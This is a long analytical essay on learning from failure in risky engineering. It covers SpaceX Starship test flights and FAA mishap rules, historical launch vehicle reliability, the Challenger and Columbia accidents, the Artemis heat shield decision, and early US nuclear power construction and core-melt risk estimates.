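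Two flights in 2026 show how SpaceX's method handles failure. Flight 12, on 22 May, was the first test of a heavily redesigned Version 3. One booster engine stopped during the climb, and several others failed to relight for the return after the stages separated, so the booster hit the Gulf of Mexico hard. The ship still made a controlled splashdown in the Indian Ocean. Parts for the next vehicle were already in production, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA requires SpaceX-led mishap investigation before resumption of Starship launches* (2026). Flight 14 reached orbit about four months after Flight 12, following one more suborbital test.

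Flight 15 lifted off on 13 November, and SpaceX aimed to catch both stages in the launch tower's mechanical arms. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX Starship Catch Brings First Upper-Stage Recovery* reports that the booster ended its return burn early after a low-fuel alarm, which left it out of position. Malik's (2026) *SpaceX says Starship Flight 15 booster aborted 'chopsticks' catch* describes how the guidance system called off the catch and steered the booster offshore, where its self-destruct system blew it up just above the water. The upper stage reached orbit, released 26 satellites and circled the Earth 14 times. The tower caught it the next day, a first for the programme, according to ABC News' *SpaceX’s Starship returns from orbit, caught by launch pad arms* (2026).

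SpaceX had made sure in advance that this kind of failure would do little damage. A booster that missed the tower could have wrecked the launch pad and kept the company from trying again soon. Because the booster diverted to the sea when it detected a problem, SpaceX lost one outdated vehicle instead.

### Costs for people outside the company

Some of Starship's failures have disrupted people outside SpaceX. In January and March 2025, on Flights 7 and 8, the ship broke up over the Caribbean. People in Florida, the Bahamas and several Caribbean islands could see the debris, and the authorities closed airspace as far north as Orlando, according to The Spokesman-Review's *FAA update grounds SpaceX Starship labeling failed booster landing as ‘mishap’*. Delayed airline passengers had not agreed to take part in a rocket test and gained little from what SpaceX learned.

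Nobody was hurt in either break-up, but that is very weak evidence that a third would be harmless. At 95% confidence, two break-ups without an injury rule out only a chance of injury above 78% per break-up. Nobody would want to improve that estimate with more break-ups, so analysts have to calculate the risk from how debris spreads and where people and aircraft are likely to be.

In the United States this is the job of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and licenses commercial launches, including SpaceX's. Its rules limit expected public casualties to 0.0001 per launch, or one in 10,000 launches. The FAA can require an investigation if, for example, debris lands outside the agreed areas or a flight does not go as planned. SpaceX runs the investigation, but the FAA oversees it and must approve the final report. The rocket may not fly again until the FAA has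 decided that whatever went wrong does not endanger the public. According to Spaceflight Now, eight of the first 12 Starship flights led to such investigations. After the second flight, the FAA required 17 corrective actions, including changes to the booster's hardware and better fire protection (Fortune, 2024).

The FAA also lets SpaceX list some failures before a flight and treat them as acceptable test damage. For Flight 9, in May 2025, the approved failures included a hard landing of the booster in the water and the loss of the ship's heat shield during re-entry, according to The Journal of Space Commerce's *FAA Requires Mishap Investigation for SpaceX Starship Flight 9*. Both stages were lost, but the FAA accepted the booster's loss as one of the approved failures and required an investigation only for the ship. This seems a sensible way to regulate fast iteration, because it lets a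 company break its own hardware in ways the regulator has already judged safe for everyone else.

But the licence doesn't remove the conflict between speed and outsiders' safety. The FAA allowed Flight 8 to go ahead while the investigation into Flight 7 was still open, and the ship broke up over the same region again. SpaceX concluded that the two failures had different causes. Before Flight 9, the FAA nearly doubled the length of the hazard area and told SpaceX to launch outside busy hours. This made a collision less likely, but a larger closed area disrupts air traffic even when the rocket works.

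A per-launch limit also allows the total risk to rise with the number of launches. The FAA's limit permits a total of 0.0015 expected casualties over 15 launches, but at 1,000 launches a year it would permit an average of one casualty every ten years. The true risk may be far below the limit, but the total is starting to matter because SpaceX is seeking permission for as many as 120 Starship launches a year from Florida alone, according to The Spokesman-Review.

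Reuse also means flying the ship back over land. The early ships came down in the ocean, but a ship returning to the tower in Texas has to cross land, and Edwards describes the one on Flight 15 descending over Mexico. The FAA reviewed the environmental effects of such returns and found they would not be significant. Safety is a separate question that depends on how likely the ship is to break up over land, and SpaceX had completed only one such return by mid-November 2026.

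### What other launchers show

SpaceX may just be an unusually good or lucky company. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, covers 19 families of launch vehicle that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Among families with at least five launches, 21 of the first 75 flights failed, or 28%. The failure rate over all 3,665 flights was about 7%. The Soviet Soyuz family accounts for 43% of those flights, but leaving it out raises the long-run rate to just about 8%.

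For the four vehicles that Benjamin and colleagues studied most closely, the chance of a loss halved about every 40 flights in the early period. They think the pace was so similar because all four programmes had the same policy of removing each unexpected fault as soon as it appeared.

This is a strong argument for speed, because the improvement depends on the number of flights rather than the number of years. SpaceX launched 165 Falcon 9s in 2025, so 40 flights took it about three months. A company that launches four times a year needs ten years to make 40 flights, and its customers lose more satellites per launch in the meantime.

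The halving doesn't go on forever, because once engineers have dealt with most of the surprises, the remaining hazards are ones they already understand but find hard or expensive to remove. Benjamin and colleagues fitted curves in which the risk from known hazards took about 770 flights to halve for Soyuz and about 115 for the Space Shuttle. They suggest that NASA worked harder on these hazards because the Shuttle carried people, although some Soyuz rockets carry people too.

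They also estimated how much of the early risk was a surprise by dividing the total early risk by the risk from known causes. A ratio of 1 means that known causes accounted for all of the early risk.

| Launcher | Circumstances | Failures in first 5 flights | Failures in all flights to 1999 | Total early risk ÷ known early risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soyuz and Molniya | New design, extreme time pressure | 3 | 88 of 1,573 (6%) | about 10 |
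| Atlas | New design, fairly strong time pressure | 3 | 39 of 297 (13%) | about 3 |
| Delta | Based on the proven Thor rocket | 1 | 14 of 271 (5%) | about 1 |

The table covers only three launchers, and the ones built in a hurry also had new designs, so the last column may not show the effect of haste. Benjamin and colleagues had no risk assessments from the time, so they inferred the known risk from the failure records. They acknowledge that other ways of estimating the initial failure rates give quite different answers.

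Haste also did no obvious lasting damage. Soyuz had the worst surprises but still ended up with a lower failure rate than Atlas. For a rocket that carries satellites, a bad start followed by a thousand good flights may be acceptable in exchange for being early.

Delta's good start also followed earlier failures. Thor had failed in five of its ten launches in its first year, and Delta's designers replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Falcon 1 and Falcon 9 seem similar. The smaller Falcon 1 failed in three of its five flights, while Falcon 9, with engines from the same family, had no total failure in its first five. If this is the right comparison, the best approach may be to fail early on something small and then use the proven parts in the vehicle that matters.

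Peter Madsen, who also co-wrote the study of NASA's near misses, examined the history of the orbital launch industry with Vinit Desai in *Failing to Learn?* (2010). They found that organisations learned more from failures than from successes, and that what they learned from failures faded more slowly. How much an organisation learned also depended on the size of the failure and on its prior experience.

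This finding supports SpaceX's willingness to let test vehicles fail. A failure points to a specific fault and forces people to look for it, whereas a success can leave several faults in place. The finding is less reassuring for a mature rocket, because an organisation that hardly ever fails has few of the failures that would teach it most. Launch records also can't show how much an organisation would have improved after a failure that bankrupted it, because it made no further launches.

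### With people aboard

Falcon 9 first carried astronauts in May 2020, after more than 80 launches. By then SpaceX could no longer change the design freely, because NASA wanted to see seven flights of the version that would carry its crews. Seven flights without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 35%, at 95% confidence, so they could not have been the main evidence that the rocket was safe. They mattered because they helped show that the earlier flight record, the ground tests and the engineers' calculations applied to the version people would ride.

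NASA also required the estimated chance of losing a crew to be no higher than 1 in 270 per mission. Demonstrating this through flights alone would take about 800 missions without a loss. SpaceX instead equipped its Crew Dragon capsule with engines that can carry it away from a failing rocket, so the crew could survive the loss of the rocket.

Those engines nearly caused a disaster themselves. In April 2019, a Crew Dragon exploded during a ground test of its escape system, a few weeks after returning from an uncrewed trip to the space station. A leaking valve had let propellant into the wrong pipes. SpaceX lost the capsule and redesigned the system before any astronaut flew. Learning from failure still worked here because the capsule was on a test stand with no crew aboard.

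This problem will soon be harder for Starship. According to ABC News, NASA wants astronauts to practise docking with it in Earth orbit on the Artemis III mission and then to land on the Moon on Artemis IV, possibly in 2028, though they may land in a rival company's lander instead. The astronauts will leave Earth on a different rocket, so an exploding Starship booster would not endanger them. But if they land in a Starship, its engines must fire again to get them off the Moon, and they will have no second vehicle there if the engines fail.

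SpaceX can rehearse parts of this mission many times near Earth, but rehearsing the whole mission is expensive because each trip to the Moon requires several extra launches to refuel the lander in orbit. SpaceX said in its 2026 prospectus that it had not yet attempted this refueling. NASA's original contract called for one uncrewed landing before the first crewed one. By the formula used for the seven Falcon 9 flights, one success rules out only failure rates above 95%.

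## The Space Shuttle: successful flights that hid the risk

The Space Shuttle carried a crew on its first launch, in April 1981, whereas SpaceX launched Falcon 9 more than 80 times before putting anyone on board. NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times before retiring it in 2011 and lost two vehicles, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003, with seven astronauts aboard each. In both cases, the fault that destroyed the vehicle had caused damage on earlier flights that landed safely.

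### Commitments that were hard to undo

A Shuttle had a winged orbiter for the crew, a large external tank of liquid fuel and two solid-fuel boosters that supplied most of the thrust for the first two minutes. NASA had promised cheap, routine access to space, and the Shuttle could be cheap only if it flew often. According to GAO, the US government's audit office, NASA originally planned up to 60 launches a year and later cut this to 24. It launched nine in 1985. After the Challenger accident, the National Academies judged that a fleet of three orbiters could sustain eight to ten launches a year.

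Solid-fuel boosters are fairly simple to build, but nobody can shut one down once it is burning. NASA gave the contract for the Shuttle's boosters to Morton Thiokol. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, NASA's evaluators ranked Thiokol last of four bidders for design and development, but officials chose it because it was by far the cheapest.

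On the first four flights, the orbiter had ejection seats for its two pilots. On 4 July 1982, the day the fourth flight landed, President Reagan announced that the Shuttle would be the country's main launcher for civilian and military payloads, and that making it fully operational was the first priority. Later crews were larger and flew without ejection seats, so they had no way to escape during the climb.

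NASA therefore had a strong incentive to complete flights. It could not fly an orbiter until it failed to see what broke, as SpaceX does with Starship, because every flight carried people and the fleet never had more than four orbiters.

### The O-rings

Thiokol sent each booster to Florida in segments, which workers there stacked. At each joint, the rim of one steel case fitted into a slot in the next, and two rubber O-rings about 7 mm thick sealed the gap. A layer of putty was meant to keep hot gas away from the rubber. Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to tighten the joint.

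In 1977 engineers filled a case with water at one and a half times the operating pressure and found that the joint opened instead, by up to 1.3 mm. The first ring therefore had to move quickly to fill a widening gap, and the second could lose contact with the metal. Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall Space Flight Center, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. In January 1978 he drafted a memo warning of gas leaks and catastrophic failure. Thiokol disputed how much the joint opened, and NASA settled for larger rings and thicker shims.

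Damage in flight first appeared on the second mission, in November 1981, when hot gas eroded a ring to a depth of 1.3 mm. This was the deepest erosion inspectors ever found on the first ring of one of these joints, but nobody reported it at the top-level review before the next launch. A year later, Marshall accepted that the second ring was not a dependable backup. NASA's rules required a backup, so a senior official signed a waiver less than a week before the sixth flight.

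NASA then made the damage more common while trying to check that the seals worked. After stacking the segments, technicians tested each joint by forcing air between the two rings, and around the start of 1984 they raised the pressure. Engineers at Marshall and Thiokol concluded that the air was blowing holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rubber at ignition. The Commission's flight-by-flight table shows signs of hot gas at the seals on two of the eight earlier flights whose boosters NASA could inspect, and on 12 of the next 15.

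The flights continued because the damage seemed acceptable based on Thiokol's calculations. Thiokol estimated that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inches (2.3 mm) of rubber, and it had shown in the laboratory that a ring missing 0.095 inches still held pressure, a margin of about 5%.

The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, attacked this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to its report. He pointed out that the designers had not intended the rings to erode at all, so any erosion meant that something was happening that they did not understand. On a flight in January 1985, gas had eaten a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared the ring to a bridge beam that cracks a third of the way through under its normal load, which would show that the bridge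 had no safety factor. The formula for predicting erosion was also little more than a curve fitted to scattered data, and some measurements were twice what it predicted.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan later named this process the *normalization of deviance*, in which people gradually accept departures from the design requirements because nothing terrible has happened so far. In Vaughan's account, the engineers and managers were mostly following their own procedures. They examined each new kind of damage, found a reason to tolerate it and flew safely, and the damage they had tolerated became the standard for judging the next flight. NASA's specialists made a mistake similar to the one participants in the near-miss experiments made in a single sitting, but they made it over several years, with the damaged parts in front of them.

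They had learned correctly that an O-ring could lose 1.3 mm of rubber and still seal, at least on the flight where it happened. But they didn't know what controlled the depth of the damage, so they couldn't tell whether the next flight would be similar.

Temperature was one of the factors that mattered. The Los Angeles Times (1986) printed the Commission's finding that these joints had shown heat damage on all three launches below 61°F (16°C), but on only four of the 21 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all three cold launches would be among the seven damaged flights is 35 in 2,024, or less than 2%. Picking 61°F as the dividing line after seeing the results exaggerates the pattern somewhat, but it was still a good reason not to launch on a much colder day.

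Challenger launched on 28 January 1986 at 36°F (2°C), 15°F colder than any earlier launch. Thiokol had advised in writing against launching below 53°F, but its managers reversed the advice while its engineers continued to object. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who made the final decision knew about neither the original advice nor the continuing objections. Nobody had thought to invite safety staff to the teleconference the night before the launch. Cold rubber is slow to spring back into shape, and the rings in the lowest joint of the right booster failed to seal. Escaping gas burned into the external tank, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after launch.

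### What the schedule did

Everyone who played a key part in the decision to launch Challenger testified that nobody outside NASA had pressed them to do so, and the Rogers Commission found no evidence to the contrary. The Commission described pressure that had built up over years, as NASA tried to meet a launch rate without enough staff, simulators or spare parts. Technicians took 45 parts from other orbiters to get Challenger ready. Many contract workers at the launch site worked 72 hours or more a week, and on 6 January 1986 fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before another Shuttle's planned lift-off. The Commission blamed the pressure on the country's reliance on the Shuttle as its main launcher, in a recommendation reprinted in NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations*.

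None of this caused the joint to leak, but the pace also limited how much NASA could learn between flights. NASA held Challenger's final readiness review while the previous mission was still in orbit. Inspectors found more O-ring damage in that mission's boosters, but they didn't finish the inspection until four days after the review. NASA was flying missions faster than it could study them, which is a bad sign in a programme that depends on learning from each flight.

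That result would probably not have stopped the launch, since similar damage had never stopped one before. Flying less often could have made it easier for managers to ground the fleet while engineers redesigned the seals, although it would not have repaired the joint itself. No manager proposed grounding the fleet for a redesign until after the accident.

Columbia's fault was in the foam that insulated the external tank. Pieces of foam had hit the orbiter since the first flight, although the design requirements allowed no such debris. Repairing the dents became routine maintenance. To comply with a federal directive, NASA later stopped using Freon to apply the foam, and the strikes unexpectedly became more frequent. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that this change alone raised the total risk of losing a crew by about 80%.

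In October 2002 a large piece of foam broke off near one of the struts that joined the tank to the orbiter. Managers let the next missions go ahead before anyone had finished investigating. On 16 January 2003 foam from the same place made a hole in the leading edge of Columbia's left wing. On 1 February hot gas entered through the hole during re-entry and destroyed the orbiter.

Later that year, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that the schedule had again influenced managers. NASA had committed itself to launching a key section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and managers had received a screensaver that counted down to the date. Treating foam as a threat to the crew could have grounded the fleet and made them miss the deadline. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue the request. They were reassured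 partly by a model of foam damage that nobody had properly tested for a strike like this one.

### How large the risk was

Before the Challenger accident, NASA's managers and working engineers gave estimates of the risk that differed by a factor of about 1,000. Feynman reports that management put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000, or about one loss in 300 years of daily launches, while working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100.

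A range safety officer had also counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of other solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that mature designs might achieve 1 in 50, and that great care might bring the rate a little below 1 in 100. Because a Shuttle had two boosters, even the lowest of these rates implied a risk of nearly 1 in 50 per flight from the boosters alone. NASA officials replied that these were uncrewed rockets, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman noted that it was unclear whether they meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

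After 30 years of flights, NASA's analysts estimated how risky the Shuttle had been at earlier dates. They took the latest probabilistic risk assessment, which included the lessons of both accidents, and applied it to the Shuttle as it had been at those dates (Hamlin, 2011, *Shuttle Risk Progression*). The table compares the results, as Benjamin and colleagues reproduce them, with the predictions.

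| Source of the estimate | Date | Risk of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| NASA management | before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| J. H. Wiggins Co., from engineering judgement | 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| R. K. Weatherwax, using more failure data | 1983 | about 1 in 35 |
| Working engineers, according to Feynman | 1986 | roughly 1 in 100 |
| NASA, partial risk assessment | 1995 | 1 in 131 |
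| NASA, unpublished analysis | 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| NASA, full risk assessments | 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| Hamlin, looking back at the first flight | 2011 | 1 in 12 |
| Hamlin, looking back at the flights before Challenger | 2011 | about 1 in 10 |

An earlier press account puts the risk of the first flights slightly higher, at 11% rather than 8%. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) cites a Florida Today report from February 2011, seven months before Hamlin presented the paper. The report gives odds of 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, ending with Challenger's last. NASA probably revised the model in between. The difference is too small to affect the argument.

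This reconstruction benefits from hindsight, because the analysts knew which two faults had each destroyed a shuttle. It also implies that NASA was lucky, because at a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of 24 safe flights is only 8%. But the estimate is consistent with the record, since by the rule of three, 24 safe flights cannot rule out even a risk of 1 in 9. At 24 launches a year, NASA would have needed 12,500 years without a loss to support management's figure.

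Hamlin's main finding is that the Shuttle's risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and then fell in steps, mostly after disasters. Engineers often assume instead that a vehicle becomes steadily safer with each flight. According to Benjamin and colleagues, the redesign after Challenger cut the risk by about 40% and the changes after Columbia cut it by about 35%. Between the two, the new foam process raised it. By the end of the program, the risk was about 1 in 90.

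Benjamin and colleagues found that risk halved steadily for the Shuttle and other launchers, but this trend smooths out these steps. The halving depended on prompt repairs, and a fault that destroys an uncrewed rocket is hard to ignore. The Shuttle's O-ring fault appeared on the second flight, but as a scorched ring on a successful mission, and it stayed in the design for 23 more flights.

NASA flew 87 missions without a loss between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, and this run of successes had much the same effect as the one before Challenger. The record could rule out only a risk of loss above about 1 in 29 per flight. Yet the 1998 analysis put the risk at 1 in 234, while foam strikes were becoming more common.

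### Too few flights, or ignored evidence?

In 2011 the Shuttle's programme manager, John Shannon, said of the early risk that "there was no way to know at the time", which is partly true. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before Challenger's last flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed risk assessment would have shown, so a careful analyst would have arrived at about 1 in 50. Weatherwax's estimate of 1 in 35 was closer, but still too low by a factor of three or more.

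But NASA didn't need the exact figure, because a risk of 1 in 50 would have been reason enough to examine the boosters closely, and engineers had been writing about the joint since 1977. Benjamin and colleagues class both accidents as underappreciated risks because people knew beforehand that cold could stop an O-ring from sealing and that foam could damage the orbiter. The National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988) found a similar problem across the programme. NASA kept a list of parts whose failure could kill the crew, with a written reason for flying each one. The Council thought these reasons served to justify the existing design, and found little effort to remove the dangers by changing it.

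The joint was one of many worries for the Shuttle's managers. The official who signed the waiver in 1983 told the Rogers Commission that people in the programme considered the boosters among the least worrisome parts of the Shuttle. The brakes and tyres had given obvious trouble, and the main engines had a long list of faults. The evidence about cold was also mixed. Thiokol had fired three boosters on the ground with joints at 40 to 49°F, and inspectors found no damage to the rings. Managers could have taken reassurance from these tests, but three clean firings rule out only a damage rate above 63%, and they took place before NASA raised the pressure of the leak test.

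There were many signs of the Shuttle's risk, so it does not fit the simplest version of the argument against fast iteration, in which a failure is so rare that nobody sees any sign of it in time. But nobody in the programme had both the authority to stop flights and a reason to treat a damaged seal as a failed test. NASA was completing iteration cycles without making the changes that should follow from them, and under pressure for a higher launch rate, it was rewarded for the number of flights.

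The main engines show that NASA could learn well under other conditions. They ran for about 250,000 seconds in total, much of it on test stands, and had 16 serious failures, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Feynman thought the engineers took these failures seriously and had solved many of the problems. Even so, NASA relaxed its rules. When turbine blades began to crack, it set their permitted life at 1,375 seconds, a running time at which inspectors had already found a crack.

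Uncrewed test flights might not have exposed the O-ring fault. If each flight had a 1 in 10 risk of losing the vehicle, ten flights would have had a 65% chance of at least one loss, from any cause. Nobody would have died, but NASA would have lost an orbiter each time. If the tests had launched in ordinary Florida weather, they might also have finished without a leak large enough to destroy the vehicle, and managers would then have had ten more successes to point to. Most likely the flights would have produced scorched rings, as the crewed flights did, and someone would still have had to decide that the scorching was a fault.

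### The Orion heat shield

NASA recently faced a similar decision after an uncrewed test. Orion is the capsule that carries astronauts around the Moon and back in the Artemis programme. Its heat shield is made of blocks of Avcoat, a material that chars and wears away during re-entry, carrying heat away with it. NASA had worked on the shield for 15 years and run about 1,000 tests before the uncrewed Artemis I mission in late 2022, and one of the main goals of that flight was to certify the shield for crews.

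Orion came back safely, but charred material had broken away from its heat shield in 103 places. NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024) adds that bolts in the shield had melted and eroded unexpectedly. The Shuttle programme in 1984 might have counted this flight as a success with acceptable damage.

Instead, NASA spent about two years looking for the cause and took roughly 200 samples from the shield. Engineers concluded that gas had built up inside the Avcoat and cracked it. Orion had dipped into the atmosphere, risen and descended again, and the gas could not escape during the gentler heating between the two dips. The cracking had not appeared in ground tests because they used higher heating rates, as FOX Weather's *Artemis II's safe return hinges on its heat shield* explains.

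The heat shield for the crewed Artemis II mission was already built, and replacing it would have meant a long delay, according to National Geographic's *Artemis II's last test*. NASA decided to fly it on a shorter path through the atmosphere so that it would spend less time in the dangerous temperature range.

Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and heat-shield researcher who flew on the first Shuttle mission after Columbia, thought NASA was repeating its old mistakes. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (2026), he argues that the tool NASA used to predict cracks relied on small, flat samples and could not predict when large pieces would come off a full-size shield. He also noted that 40 to 45% of the medium and large pieces had broken away during the first dip, so changing the later part of the path would do little good. NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, opened a review meeting in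 January 2026 by announcing that the decision was final.

Other outsiders were more comfortable. Danny Olivas, a former astronaut who served on an independent review team, told CNN that this was "a deviant heat shield" that NASA would not want to give its astronauts, but that NASA understood the problem (KEYT). NASA had also studied what would happen if large sections of the shield failed, and concluded that the structure underneath would hold and the crew would survive (Aerospace News, 2026).

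Artemis II returned on 10 April 2026 with its four astronauts unharmed. One safe landing is very weak evidence of safety, since every Shuttle flight before Challenger also landed safely. The condition of the heat shield is more informative. NASA found nine spots of lost char, compared with 103 on Artemis I, and attributes the improvement to the new re-entry path. This counts against Camarda's view that changing the path would achieve little. With the Shuttle's O-rings, by contrast, damage became more common while NASA kept predicting that it would be acceptable.

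Still, NASA flew four people on Artemis II with a heat shield it would not have chosen, partly because a better one would have taken too long. It had also never flown the new reentry path without a crew. Ed Pope, a heat-shield expert quoted in Scientific American's *Heat shield worries resurface as the Artemis II moon mission nears reentry*, saw the decision to change the shield for Artemis III as an admission that the old one carried a known risk.

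The new shield has more uniform blocks that let gas escape more consistently. Its first flight, Artemis III, will go only to low Earth orbit. A capsule returning from there travels more slowly and heats up much less than one returning from the Moon. If NASA keeps to its current plan, the new design will make its first return from the Moon on Artemis IV in 2028, with astronauts aboard.

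## Nuclear power: building faster than experience came in

A rocket's makers learn within minutes of lift-off whether it works, but a large nuclear power station takes years to build and must then run for many more before its rarer faults show up. American electricity companies in the 1960s bought such stations without waiting for that operating experience.

### Seventy gigawatts on order

The first US stations were small. Shippingport, near Pittsburgh, opened in 1957 with a modified naval reactor of 60 MW, and Yankee Rowe in Massachusetts followed with 160 MW, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*. In 1963 General Electric sold Oyster Creek, a station of more than 500 MW, to a New Jersey utility at a fixed price. By 1968 manufacturers were taking orders for stations six times the size of the largest then running, according to Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, two critics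 of the industry quoted in the Texas Observer (1979).

*Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) describes how the boom began. Congress had already capped the owners' liability for accidents. General Electric and Westinghouse then sold 14 stations at fixed prices and lost heavily on them, but the low prices led other utilities to think that nuclear power had become cheap. The two firms stopped offering fixed prices in mid-1966. Over the next year and a half, utilities ordered 44 more stations anyway, this time bearing the risk of rising construction costs. By the time the first full-size stations started up in the late 1960s, utilities had ordered 70 GW of capacity.

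The number of stations a country orders before it has any operating experience is roughly the number ordered per year multiplied by the years each takes to build. Oyster Creek took about six years from order to operation. At that pace, an industry that orders ten stations a year will have ordered 60 before the first produces any electricity. If the first has a design flaw, many of the others probably share it, and engineers must correct it in steel and concrete that are already in place. Ordering faster does not bring the first operating experience any sooner, but it increases the number of stations that may need correction. SpaceX also builds its next Starship before it flies the current one, but a flaw would affect only a few vehicles.

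The US Energy Information Administration later compared utilities' cost estimates for 75 reactors with the actual costs. The table gives its averages, which Gillespie and colleagues reproduce, in 1982 dollars per kilowatt of capacity.

| Construction began | Reactors | Estimate at the start | Estimate when half built | Final cost | Final cost ÷ first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | 11 | $298 | $414 | $623 | 2.1 |
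| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $552 | $1,062 | 2.9 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $683 | $1,407 | 3.5 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $824 | $1,891 | 3.2 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $1,132 | $2,346 | 3.8 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $1,065 | $2,132 | 2.7 |

Utilities that started building reactors in 1974 and 1975 underestimated costs by more than those that had started eight years earlier, although the industry had predicted that learning by doing would lower costs and make estimates more accurate. From 1970 on, a reactor ended up costing at least twice what its owner expected when it was half built. The slight improvement in the last row disappears when the later reactors that the agency left out are included.

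Size was part of the problem. Manufacturers expected large reactors to be cheaper per kilowatt. The agency's analysis suggests that a reactor 25% larger would have cost about 12% less per kilowatt if it had taken no longer to build. But it took about 18% longer, which added about 22% to the cost. Together, the two effects (0.88 × 1.22) made the larger reactor about 7% more expensive per kilowatt. Nobody could have measured this in 1966 because no large reactor had been finished.

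Experience was also spread across many utilities. About half of the 61 utilities with nuclear stations bought a single reactor, so they had no second project on which to use what they had learned. Hiring a contractor with more nuclear experience made no statistically significant difference to cost. Utilities that managed construction themselves paid about 35% less, but few utilities did so.

Defenders of the industry often blame regulators, who kept adding safety requirements while stations were under construction. Gillespie and colleagues think the existing data can't separate the cost of new rules from the cost of complicated designs. The two explanations partly overlap, though. Some of the new rules were lessons from the first reactors, and they were expensive because dozens of other reactors were already half built when the rules arrived.

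### An early choice of reactor

Every commercial reactor that US utilities bought in this period cooled its core with ordinary water, which engineers call light water. Rival designs used heavy water, liquid sodium or organic liquids. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, explains the dominance of light water as a case of *lock-in*. When technologies improve with use, one that gets ahead early can take the whole market even if another would have been better in the end. Cowan reports that light water is considered inferior to other types, and attributes its dominance largely to an early start. The US Navy had developed it for submarines, which is why Shippingport had a naval reactor.

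Suppose each doubling of the number built cuts a reactor's cost by 20%. The first unit of type A costs 100 and the sixteenth costs 41. Type B would cost 80 for its first unit and 33 for its sixteenth. But once utilities have built 16 of type A, a buyer can pay 41 for A or 80 for B. Each buyer sensibly chooses A, so nobody builds enough of type B to discover that it could become cheaper.

American reactors became more expensive as utilities built more of them, so falling costs can't be the whole explanation. Buyers may have preferred a reactor type they could order immediately from two large firms. When General Electric made its first fixed-price offer, the demonstration stations for other types were unfinished, in technical trouble or already abandoned.

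It is also unclear whether light water was the wrong choice. Gillespie and colleagues note that it was the most economical and reliable type in the government's own experiments and demonstration stations. One rival was the *breeder reactor*, which makes new fuel as it runs. A small experimental breeder suffered a core meltdown in 1955. A safety committee advised the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that both promoted and regulated nuclear power, to do more research before building a larger one. The Commission committed itself to the Fermi breeder station near Detroit before finishing the licensing hearings. Fermi's core partly melted in 1966, three years after it started up.

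So light-water reactors may have won partly on merit. But the demonstrations were few and small, and the boom in orders gave manufacturers little reason to keep exploring alternatives. When a country builds one design over and over quickly, it can end up with far fewer designs to learn from.

### One core melt in 20,000 reactor-years

The worst ordinary accident at a power reactor is a *core melt*, in which the fuel overheats and may release radioactive material. Observing how often this happens would take too long to be a practical basis for licensing reactors. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 20,000 reactor-years takes 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt, or 600 years for a fleet of 100 reactors.

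Analysts therefore had to calculate the risk. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full probabilistic risk assessment of modern reactors. A team led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen traced how failures of pumps and valves could combine with human error to leave a core without cooling, and estimated one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years.

Benjamin and colleagues calculated in 2014 that the world's commercial reactors then had three core-melt accidents in about 15,000 reactor-years, or one per 5,000. The first two, at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, happened within the first 4,000 reactor-years, a rate of one per 2,000. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that the real risk in 1975 was four to ten times the study's figure.

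At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought it had closed. No instrument showed them directly how much water covered the core, and another gauge made the system appear too full. They cut back the emergency pumps, which had started correctly, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped. The study had covered failures of emergency cooling, but not the possibility that poor instruments would lead people to turn the cooling down.

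Eighteen months before this accident, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse station in Ohio, and operators there had also cut back the emergency cooling. That reactor was at 9% power, and the operators discovered the open valve after about 20 minutes, before any damage occurred. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors urged it to warn its other customers, but no warning reached Three Mile Island in time.

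On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine were running a safety test. They had disabled several protective systems and withdrawn most of the control rods. In this design, the chain reaction sped up as cooling water turned to steam, and the rods' graphite tips briefly sped it up further when the rods went back in. When the operators pressed the shutdown button, the reactor exploded. Benjamin and colleagues class the operators' actions as *errors of commission*, in which people do something harmful rather than forget to do something necessary. Risk analysts at the time didn't model such errors because there is no obvious limit to the harmful things a person might do. Physicists had seen the effect of the graphite tips in start-up tests at another Soviet reactor in 1983, but no one had changed the rods.

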